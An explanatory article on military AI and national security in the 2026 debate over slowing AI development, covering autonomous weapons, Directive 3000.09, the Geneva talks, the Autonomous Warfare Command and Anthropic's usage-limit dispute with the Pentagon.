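# Military AI and National Security in the Debate over Slowing AI Development

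## What the dispute is about

Military AI is part of a wider debate over whether to slow the development of artificial intelligence. Some people want AI slowed or limited because of its effects on war and on rivalry between states. Governments, especially the US government, have mostly replied that a country that slows down gives its rivals an advantage.

The two views came into direct conflict in September 2026. On the 12th, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading AI company, called on AI companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. The heads of several competitors, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, backed the call, as The Straits Times reported in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. On the 13th, President Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted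 to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI, wins", according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026).

Trump claimed that the warnings are exaggerated and that the United States must not lose its lead. Amodei rejects the first claim but accepts the second. The September essay also warned that if China pulled ahead in AI, America and everyone else would be in "grave danger", a line quoted in TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. A fair part of the dispute is therefore between people who agree that it matters who is ahead but disagree about what that justifies.

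### Limits on uses and limits on development

A lot of confusion comes from treating two different kinds of restraint as one.

A limit on use bars armed forces, or anyone else, from doing certain things with AI. In November 2024, for example, the United States and China agreed that they should not delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI. *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), an opinion piece in The Korea Times, offers this agreement as a precedent for wider cooperation. The agreement did not require either government to give up chips or cancel the training of any model. A treaty against weapons that choose their own targets would also be a limit on use.

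A limit on development restricts the making of general-purpose models, regardless of their later use. The mildest form is pacing, which slows the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. A pause halts the training of more capable models, either for a fixed time or until certain conditions hold. A prohibition would forbid a whole class of system, usually superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

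Pacing AI development and pausing it get confused in practice. Amodei wrote in September that pacing does not mean halting model training, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". Yet the day after the first essay, House Speaker Mike Johnson argued on CNN against a moratorium.

Amodei has also ranked possible agreements between governments from easiest to hardest to reach, according to the Associated Press's *The problem with slowing down AI*. The easiest is a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as producing biological weapons. The next is an agreement to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The third is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, the process by which AI models develop improved versions of themselves. The hardest is a commitment to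 slow AI development overall, or even pause it.

The ranking puts both kinds of restraint on one scale, which is convenient for diplomacy but can mislead. The nuclear promise of 2024 shows that the United States and China can agree to rule out a use that neither wants, but it is much weaker evidence that they could agree to slow something both want. Agreements at the bottom of the scale also can't replace those at the top, since a treaty about drones does very little for someone who fears losing control of a superintelligence.

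### Why slowing civilian AI slows military AI

Military AI means any AI that armed forces use, from logistics and intelligence analysis to targeting and weapons. One example is the Maven Smart System, American software for intelligence and targeting. The Pentagon made it a formal program of record in March 2026, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

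The dispute also concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the companies that build them. These models are not designed for one customer or one job. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that a model it had not released, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. A software company could use that ability to repair its products, and an intelligence service could use it to break into someone else's. People call general models "dual use" for this reason, and there is no obvious way to slow civilian development alone.

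In the United States the link is official policy. In June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a directive on AI in national security. It orders defence and intelligence agencies to adapt commercial or open-source AI, and allows them to develop their own where commercial products are inadequate. They must give national security staff the most advanced frontier models "without delay". The directive gave the Secretary of War and the intelligence chiefs 120 days to rework their purchasing to close the gap between the AI available to the public and the AI available to their own staff.

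Under that policy, the American military's best general-purpose model is roughly whatever commercial companies have most recently built. If the companies slow down, the military gets better models more slowly. This dependence gives much of its force to the ceded-advantage argument, the claim that a country that slows its AI development hands military and economic advantage to rivals that do not. It also gives a government concerned about its armed forces a reason to resist a slowdown, even when the slowdown's supporters are worried about something else, such as criminals using AI for cyberattacks.

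Military AI and frontier training are less closely linked than either side sometimes implies. CSIS reports that narrow AI functions such as automatic target recognition and navigation assistance are already routine in Ukraine. Halting frontier training would not ground the drones that use them, and a ban on autonomous weapons would not require Anthropic or OpenAI to slow their training. Military dependence on frontier models is probably strongest in cyber operations, analysis and planning, and weakest in target recognition on small drones.

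### Autonomous weapons and the human in the loop

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This is close to the wording of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The definition depends on the role left to the person and hardly at all on how sophisticated the software is. However, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, the term has no settled meaning, and people routinely conflate several narrower categories.

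Even the standard example, Russia's V2U drone, is best treated as only the nearest thing to a clear case of full autonomy. CSIS describes it as fully autonomous, but also says that no one has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy aboard a drone and that Russia has come closest.

CSIS wants the Pentagon to widen its definition of an autonomous weapon to include software that can pick targets and direct other weapons without further human intervention. There is a decent argument for this, since the decision to strike may increasingly be made in the command software and not in the weapon it directs. But the change would also blur the line between the two kinds of restraint, because a rule about weapons could also apply to a general-purpose model if that model were used in the command software.

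"Human in the loop" means that a person must make or approve a decision before a machine acts on it. Some "fire and forget" guided missiles meet this requirement because a person chooses the target before the missile finds its own way there. The Congressional Research Service distinguishes this from a human "on the loop", who watches the weapon and can stop it, and from a human "out of the loop", which describes an autonomous weapon.

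The US military has no general rule that a human must be kept in the loop, though Americans often assume it does. The Congressional Research Service points out that US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons. The Department of War requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a 2018 government paper described "appropriate" as a flexible term. Someone can exercise that judgment by deciding when and where to release a weapon, without approving each target it attacks.

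The Pentagon's language has been shifting as well. In April 2026 it approved new targeting doctrine without announcing it, and Bloomberg later obtained a copy, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop" and discusses future systems in which AI starts an action while a person monitors it. When asked about this, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true, because the official was describing the present and the doctrine's new chapter is about the future.

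### Chips, copying and fear

Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. Anthropic calls it the most important ingredient of frontier AI. The Korea Times puts the American share of world AI computing capacity at roughly 75 percent, China's at 15 percent and the European Union's at about 5 percent. People who want to slow AI development, their own or someone else's, tend to start by restricting compute.

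Governments already slow each other's AI development through export controls, which limit the sale of goods or technology abroad. In this debate, the relevant controls are the American restrictions on sending advanced chips to China. In written testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives in April 2026, Kyle Chan said that Chinese AI companies, especially start-ups, are short of compute because of these controls and because they have less money to spend. Export controls are, in effect, a slowdown for one side only. Many people who reject any restraint on American companies are content with them, as are some who want restraint at home.

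Distillation, the training of an AI model on the outputs of a stronger one, offers a way around the shortage. Anthropic says that Chinese companies have used thousands of fake accounts to collect American models' answers and replicate their abilities, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*. Anthropic has an interest in making this accusation because it competes with these companies, but the White House shares its concern. NSPM-11 orders agencies to help private companies guard against "malicious distillation attacks". If distillation works well, a lead in chips gives less of an advantage than it appears to. The copier's progress would also depend partly on the leader's, so if the leader slowed down, there would be less to copy.

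In international relations, a security dilemma arises when steps that one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe, so they respond in kind. American policy on autonomous weapons fits this pattern. Senior defence officials have said that the United States may be compelled to develop such weapons if its competitors do, and the 2026 targeting doctrine cites adversaries' advances in AI as a reason why US forces may need "completely autonomous systems". A military planner in Beijing or Moscow who reads those statements has the same reason to hurry, even if nobody wants a war. Axios applies a related model from game theory, the prisoner's dilemma, to AI companies.

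Even a call for restraint can feed the suspicion. TechRadar reported that Beijing described the American executives' September appeals as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". That reading was not hard to reach, because Amodei had warned about a Chinese lead in the same essay that asked for a slowdown.

### Who wants what

Most people who take part in the argument hold some version of one of these positions, and a few hold more than one.

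- Limit the weapons: about 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations want a ban on lethal autonomous weapons before their use spreads, by the Congressional Research Service's count, and that demand does not depend on how fast general AI advances.
- Slow development, because rivalry is what makes it dangerous: more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have signed a petition for an international framework that could slow AI down, and one signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared what is coming to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction".
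- Keep going, because rivals will: this is Trump's position and also Johnson's, who told CNN that a rush by Congress to regulate would lose the race to China.
- Keep a lead and slow down within it: Amodei wants a slower pace at home together with chip restrictions and measures against model theft and unauthorised distillation, so that China cannot use the time to overtake, as set out in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.
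- Doubt that there is a race of the kind described: sceptics can point to Chan's testimony that China's national programmes aim at putting AI to work in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices, although Chan also told the committee that China's military has long sought AI for offence and defence.

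## The case for limiting autonomous weapons

People who want to limit autonomous weapons disagree about which ones to ban, and some of their arguments support a narrow ban much better than a broad one.

In July 2015 AI researchers called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control" in an open letter hosted by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI. The proposed ban did not cover cruise missiles or remotely piloted drones, because people choose those weapons' targets. According to Stop Killer Robots' (2015) copy of the letter, 2,981 AI and robotics researchers and 17,190 other people signed it. Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk both signed.

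Stop Killer Robots, a campaign coalition, now asks for a ban on every autonomous weapon that targets people in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, agrees on that point but says it doesn't want to ban all autonomous weapons. Under the two-tier approach it proposed in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), states would prohibit weapons that target people directly and those whose effects nobody can predict, and would restrict the rest by type of target, area, duration, situation and scale of use.

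### Which weapons have chosen their own targets

Under the usual definition, a weapon is autonomous if it, rather than a person, picks the target. There is less evidence of this happening than news reports suggest, since they often call any drone with AI on board autonomous. Just Security reviewed several of the best-known systems. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) covers the drones commonly used in the Ukraine war, and Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026) relays a New York Times investigation of a Russian strike on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia.

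| Weapon | What people did | What the machine did | How autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy, an Israeli drone, from the early 1990s | Launched it | Found and attacked enemy radars | Arguably fully, against radars only |
| Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, in Libya's civil war | Disputed: the maker says an operator carries out each strike | Reportedly attacked convoys and retreating fighters without a data link | Disputed |
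| V2U, a Russian drone, from February 2025 | Launched it | Reportedly selects and attacks targets without an operator | Reportedly fully |
| Ukrainian drones in Operation Spiderweb, June 2025 | Picked the final groups of targets on screen | Flew on after losing the signal, ranked targets and detonated | Partly |
| Many drones in the Ukraine war | Direct the drone towards a target | Takes control for the last 500 metres | Partly |
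| Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | Programmed it to fly to the area | Reportedly chose what to hit | Reportedly fully |

In the Zaporizhzhia strike, the most troubling of these, the drone hit a petrol station and killed three civilians, including a 19-year-old student. Ukrainian investigators and experts who examined the wreckage reported an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer that can run machine vision, and said the drone could operate without parts for remote piloting. If so, nobody could have approved the target in the final moments. But the evidence comes from one side of a war, and the wreckage may not reveal everything loaded into the software before launch.

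Official bodies have been more cautious. The ICRC wrote in June 2026 that autonomous weapons "are already a reality", but Swissinfo reported that at a press conference ahead of the November talks, neither the ICRC nor the UN could confirm that anyone had ever used them. In November, experts told the news agency DPA much the same about fully autonomous lethal weapons, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. Part of the disagreement is over definitions. Autonomous weapons are not new if the term includes the Harpy, which has been used against radars for three decades, but their use is still unconfirmed if the term covers only machines that hunt people.

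Several other examples raised in the debate are weak evidence about autonomous weapons. Mother Jones reports that Israel's military used AI to detect hundreds of thousands of targets between October 2023 and the end of 2025, but software that proposes a target is different from a weapon that attacks one on its own. In Sudan, drones killed more than 1,630 civilians between January and October 2026, according to a UN figure cited in allAfrica's *Africa Cannot Afford to Delay Regulating Autonomous Weapons*. These deaths show the harm cheap drones do to civilians, but the article cautions that such incidents do not establish autonomous targeting.

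### Telling soldiers from civilians

The laws of war require attackers to aim only at fighters and military objects, a rule called distinction. A second rule, proportionality, forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military gain. Critics say that machines can't apply either rule. A soldier who is surrendering or badly wounded is no longer a lawful target, and recognising this requires understanding the situation as well as seeing it clearly. In *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, Alexander Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute writes that the technology by itself is unlikely to tell civilians from soldiers on a modern battlefield.

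This argument is strong for weapons that target people but much weaker for those that target objects. An operating military radar can be identified by its signal, and a warship at sea is hard to mistake for anything else. Judging proportionality is harder, even for these targets, because a radar may stand next to a hospital and the weapon would need some way to value the lives of the people inside. The ICRC's second tier addresses this by having people limit the place and time of an attack narrowly enough that they can judge proportionality themselves beforehand.

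The military reply is that machines could be more precise than people. Help Net Security's commentary favours red lines but still expects responsible governments to use autonomous weapons to hit legitimate targets more accurately. The Week's *The United Nations aims to curb ‘killer robots’* repeats a claim from The Economist that some experts think it possible to "encode the Geneva Conventions into AI weapons", but nobody has proposed this in the UN talks.

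The ICRC argues that people who promote new weapons usually promise precision, but that today's most technologically sophisticated wars have brought "widespread and indiscriminate devastation." That is a fair reason to distrust the promise, but it doesn't show that software chooses targets worse than soldiers do, because people still controlled most of the weapons in those wars. Settling the question would require error rates for machines and soldiers in the same conditions, which the public debate mostly lacks.

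Some opponents would object to autonomous weapons at any error rate. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told NPR that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm is "not something that you can fix with better technology" (WUWM, *Killer robots*, 2026). This objection does not depend on the argument about distinction, but its critics will ask why the victim should care whether a person or an algorithm decided. Most countries have already acted on a similar view by banning anti-personnel landmines, which also kill without anyone deciding on the victim.

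### Who answers for a wrongful killing

Hinds also said that you can't hold a machine accountable for breaking the law. Opponents of a treaty don't dispute this. The United States and Russia argue that existing law is enough, and existing law puts duties on states and people. Hinds agrees that the commander remains responsible for making sure any use of force is lawful.

Proving fault is difficult. Criminal law generally looks for someone who intended the harm or knew that it was likely, and the ICRC says that people who launch autonomous weapons probably won't know who or what they will strike, or when. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a formation of enemy tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. The tanks scatter for cover before the drones arrive, so the swarm searches for them one by one and carries out an unlawful attack. It is unclear whether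 the commander could be held responsible, since the formation he or she approved as the target no longer existed by the time the drones arrived.

It is too strong to claim that no one answers for the harm autonomous weapons do. A commander who sends one into a crowded city has made a reckless decision that a court could examine, and a government that does so on purpose has committed an ordinary war crime. The accountability gap concerns careful people whose weapons did something they couldn't foresee. Tighter limits on where and for how long the weapons operate would shrink that gap, and so would records of what the software did. In September 2026, however, negotiators in Geneva dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability from their draft rules after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks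 on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Investigators will need weapons to have some of these properties if they are to hold people accountable under existing law.

### Cheap weapons in many hands

The 2015 signatories predicted that autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". Unlike nuclear weapons, they don't need rare materials, so every significant military power could mass-produce them, and terrorists, dictators and warlords would eventually buy them on the black market. The signatories warned that the weapons would be ideal for assassination and for killing members of one ethnic group.

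Part of this has come true. The computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone was a commercial Nvidia product not designed for weapons. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told NPR that individuals and criminal groups can already buy autonomous weapons easily or even build them. But the better-documented cases of machines choosing targets involve government forces. The feared attack by a small group with a self-targeting swarm is still a forecast, though a plausible one given how little the parts cost.

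Armed forces want these weapons for the same qualities. Blanchard notes that they can go where commanders won't risk people, that they help an army that is short of soldiers, and that losing a cheap one costs far less than losing a fighter jet. Ukraine, for example, was outgunned and benefited from cheap drones, most of them under human control. According to an estimate in The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026), drones account for about 70 percent of Russian casualties. The 2015 signatories acknowledged that replacing soldiers with machines saves lives on the side that owns them, but worried that it would also make going to war easier.

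Weapons that need few operators are useful to a democracy that wants to bring its soldiers home alive, but also to a ruler who fears that soldiers would refuse to fire on a crowd. Proliferation gives states more reason to worry than to expect a treaty to help, because a treaty among armies would do little to stop a criminal from fitting a hobby drone with a camera and free software. It is still a reason to limit what large manufacturers build and export, since a militia can obtain a finished, reliable weapon more easily than it can develop one.

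### Arms races, jamming and rivals who cheat

The 2015 letter's signatories wrote that a global arms race would be "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushed ahead with autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) reported that 166 countries voted in December 2024 for a General Assembly resolution that listed an emerging arms race and proliferation to armed groups among the dangers of these weapons.

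Something like a race toward autonomous weapons is now under way, and it began with small technical additions rather than one power's decision to build such weapons. In Ukraine, jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so a drone that can finish an attack without a signal gets through when a remote-controlled one fails. The drone first steers itself for the last few hundred metres, then finds its own way to the area, then picks among the vehicles it sees there. An army that is losing drones to jamming has an immediate reason to take the next step, and a treaty would have to draw its line somewhere between these steps.

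Speed is the other practical argument for autonomy. When many missiles or drones attack a ship at once, its crew may not have time to approve each shot. This is a good objection to a total ban, but the ICRC's proposal largely avoids it by allowing machines to shoot down missiles under restrictions. Jamming is a stronger objection to the proposal, which would ban autonomous weapons that target people, because a drone that has lost its signal over a battlefield may well be targeting soldiers.

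Another fear is that rivals would sign a treaty and cheat, or never sign. American officials don't want to limit their ability to fight a possible war with China, according to The Week. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* quotes a Russian diplomat who said at the UN in 2023, "We understand that for many delegations the priority is human control," and added that Russia's priorities were "somewhat different". Compliance would also be hard to check, because the difference between a partly and a fully autonomous drone can be a software setting.

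The ICRC points to treaties that worked, above all the ban on blinding laser weapons, which states agreed to before the weapons were in wide use. Autonomous drones are already in wide use. The ICRC also cites the landmine treaty, but that has become a weaker precedent. *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*, in The Straits Times, noted that several European countries have recently left the treaty because of threats from Russia. They had accepted its humanitarian limits in peacetime. Stop Killer Robots thinks willing states should make a law on autonomous weapons even if others stay out. That could influence what many countries buy and how they fight, but it wouldn't make Russia give up its weapons.

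### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The United States has had a policy on autonomous weapons since 2012, when the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the directive, called the January 2023 version its first major update (Scharre, 2023). The current text, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers both partly and fully autonomous weapons, and one of its purposes is to make failures rarer and less harmful.

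Besides "appropriate levels of human judgment", the Directive requires the people who authorise or operate these weapons to follow the law of war, any applicable treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement, according to the Department of War. The weapon must have proved reliable and suitable under realistic conditions, and any AI in it must comply with the department's ethical principles for AI. Senior Pentagon officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Human-supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from this approval.

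Human Rights Watch (2023) reviewed the 2023 version of the Directive within weeks and called it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. The criticism has some force, because a directive binds only the department that wrote it, and that department can rewrite it. In practice, American policy has allowed less autonomy than the technology makes possible. Just Security interprets the Directive as not currently authorising any offensive, fully autonomous weapon, though the Pentagon has never said directly that it isn't using one. Altius drones, made by the American company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still decide whether to attack. The maker and the military have chosen this restraint, and either could reverse it without building a new drone.

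In a June 2026 memorandum on AI and national security, Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September, to update the Directive. WTOP News' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reported that he wanted the new version to reflect AI's growing abilities while respecting the chain of command. Around the same time, Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, said he could imagine AI determining which targets to hit, provided that people could be confident it would deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered". The Pentagon would have to earn that confidence through realistic testing, so any change to the testing requirement would matter more than a change to the phrase about human judgment.

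### The Geneva talks and the vote count

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This 1980 treaty has 128 member states and bans or restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its members decide by consensus, so one country can block what all the others want. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) accuses India, Israel, Russia and the United States in particular of using this rule to stop negotiations on a treaty on autonomous weapons.

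Progress was slow. In 2019 states agreed on guiding principles, including that the law of armed conflict applies to these weapons and that people remain responsible for their use. The treaty's five-yearly review conference ended in 2021 with a promise to continue talks, as Cyprus Mail's *U.N. talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021) reported.

Supporters of a treaty then turned to the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto but resolutions aren't binding. The first resolution passed in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. The second passed a year later by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions and Belarus, North Korea and Russia opposed. The United States had kept any mandate for treaty negotiations out of that text. In October 2026 the Assembly's First Committee passed a resolution that did call for negotiations, by 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United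 States and Israel joined the three earlier opponents in voting against it.

A senior diplomat told Reuters in September that the American position had hardened over the previous six months (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). The United States wanted something closer to guidelines, a position that Russia, India and Turkey supported. It also lobbied at least six countries over the draft text. The September 5 version kept a statement that complying with international law requires human control and judgment, but dropped references to ethics and to the design and development of weapons.

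The next review conference opened on November 16. Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda, with no support from any other state. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed negotiating a rule book, while the United States proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines. On November 21, the delegates agreed that government experts will spend two years developing an "instrument" and will recommend whether it should be legally binding.

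Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, complained in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) that states had agreed to talk for a 14th year "while these weapons enable atrocities".

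Nakamitsu has a point, since the experts are now supposed to write rules, and in 2021 they were only supposed to discuss them. The United States got neither the five years it wanted nor a guarantee that the result will be optional. But decisions still require consensus, so any government that dislikes the text can block it in 2028.

Stop Killer Robots explains that under Article 8 of the convention, a majority of member states can call a negotiating conference without waiting for the rest. A majority is 65, and 70 members had said they supported negotiations by September. They may hesitate to use the procedure, because a treaty without the United States, Russia and Israel would leave out some of the countries whose weapons prompted it.

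### The Autonomous Warfare Command

While the diplomats argued, the Pentagon was reorganising itself to buy and use far more unmanned weapons. On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. He said that cheap computing, superintelligence and commercial manufacturing had led to "the proliferation of low-cost, high-precision strike". In an accompanying memo, he argued that cheap, precise weapons now threaten the expensive ships, aircraft and vehicles on which the United States relies, and concluded that the country needs more such weapons, according to Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026). The 2015 signatories had expected much the same proliferation but concluded that states should ban the weapons.

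Under a further memo, dated November 30, the command is to begin operating by October 1, 2027, and the Pentagon is to send Trump its choice of commander by January 7 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command's mission is to work with industry to quickly build large numbers of affordable unmanned systems while "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive enemy equipment with cheap weapons, or at least not using expensive weapons to destroy cheap equipment.

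The command's name suggests more independence for machines than the plans do, because "autonomous" here covers nearly anything without a crew. The Army, which is setting up a similar command, wants to field autonomous supply boats and minefield-clearing machines by fiscal 2028, along with autonomous artillery, rockets and missiles. The objections about killing don't apply to supply boats, and the weapons would still come under Directive 3000.09. But the plans give the Pentagon a large institution whose budgets, careers and suppliers depend on unmanned weapons, and its experts will have a say in any future limits.

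Congress could still change the design. Vincent reports that a new command needs legislation. But National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says the president can create one under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days. It adds that the Senate would have to confirm the commander, and that the special budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may need a new statute. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the annual defence bill includes a similar body, the Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, with narrower powers to buy weapons.

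## Companies and employees that refused military work

Private companies build most of the AI that armed forces want, so a company or its staff can try to limit military AI without waiting for a treaty. Google's employees did so in 2018. Google and OpenAI both later loosened their rules against military uses. Anthropic kept two limits in 2026 and ended up in court against the Pentagon.

### Google and Project Maven

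In April 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven to apply machine learning to drone footage, which was arriving faster than analysts could watch it. The software marked objects such as vehicles, and analysts decided what to do about them. Google supplied some of the technology. When its role became public in 2018, more than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to cancel the contract because Google "should not be in the business of war". About a dozen employees resigned.

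That June, Google told staff it would let the contract lapse in 2019, and Pichai published a set of AI principles. Google promised not to build weapons, other technology whose main purpose was to injure people, or surveillance tools that violated international norms. The promise was narrower than the employees' demand. Pichai wrote that Google would still work with the military on cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

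The protesting employees objected to helping with war at all. This went further than opposing autonomous weapons, since Maven's software didn't choose targets. Their critics replied by pointing to China. In March 2019 General Joseph Dunford, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told senators that Google's work in China was indirectly benefiting the Chinese military. He complained that an American company was turning down its own country's armed forces while helping a rival's.

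Maven carried on without Google. Palantir, a data-analysis company, built the Maven Smart System that the Pentagon uses today.

### OpenAI and Google loosen their rules

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies banned "military and warfare" uses of its models. The company then removed that phrase but kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons or harm people. It said some national security work fitted its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was developing with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with Anduril to improve defences against drones, which is very different from targeting people but still far from the earlier ban on military uses.

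Google dropped its pledges on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. In a blog post, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that "democracies should lead in AI development". Hassabis had signed the 2015 open letter against autonomous weapons. In its revised principles, Google still promised human oversight and respect for international law, but no longer ruled out any particular type of weapon.

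This was close to the ceded-advantage argument, though made by a company rather than a government. It may well have been sincere, but it doesn't fully explain the change, because the old pledge also kept Google out of a growing market. By the end of that summer the Pentagon had signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

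Anthropic refused some military uses of its AI, but not military work in general. American defence and intelligence agencies have used its main model, Claude, since 2024, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

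Those limits were written terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing, and it couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do. The Pentagon didn't treat the limits as a danger at the time, and gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy, ordering that every contract for AI services allow "any lawful use".

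Anthropic had a different reason for each limit. On surveillance, it argued that AI enables practices that existing law was not written to address, so "lawful" was too weak a safeguard. On weapons, it argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the consequences of a mistake. Amodei told the Pentagon in a January email that the proposals were based on knowledge of how the models fail and were not an attempt to second-guess military expertise.

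The Pentagon responded by insisting that it, "not a private company", must decide what its AI tools can safely do, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the negotiations, also accused Anthropic of wanting an approval role in operations. He later said that Anthropic's leaders had told him at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a limit.

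If that account is right, the offer was poor, because commanders do not want to call a supplier during an attack. But the California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over operations beyond its usage limits. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

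### Amodei's view of autonomous weapons

Amodei does not reject autonomous weapons outright, although Anthropic's refusal can give that impression. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay published in January during the negotiations, Amodei (2026) wrote that such weapons have legitimate uses in defending democracy. Drones have been key to Ukraine's defence and would probably be key to Taiwan's. He supports arming democracies with AI because he sees no other way to resist autocracies that have it.

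Amodei worries that a drone army would leave too few "fingers on the button", in democracies as well as autocracies. Rulers have always needed soldiers and police to carry out their orders, and some refuse. A swarm of millions of armed drones, coordinated by powerful AI, would remove that check. It could defeat other armies and follow every citizen in its own country. In March he warned that misused AI could let one leader control a drone army of 10 million, Business Today (2026) reported.

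Amodei argues in the essay that democracies should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He considers domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda always illegitimate. He calls for great caution with autonomous weapons and new forms of oversight, perhaps involving branches of government other than the executive. He also suggests that some offensive uses of these weapons should count as crimes against humanity.

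Anthropic had different reasons for its two limits. Better technology could remove the company's stated objection to autonomous weapons, though not Amodei's worry about who commands them. A more reliable Claude would not make mass surveillance acceptable to him, and might make the surveillance worse.

### The ultimatum and the ban

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it didn't, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government shut a supplier out of sensitive systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits.

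The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one implied that Claude was too dangerous to buy and the other that it was too important to do without.

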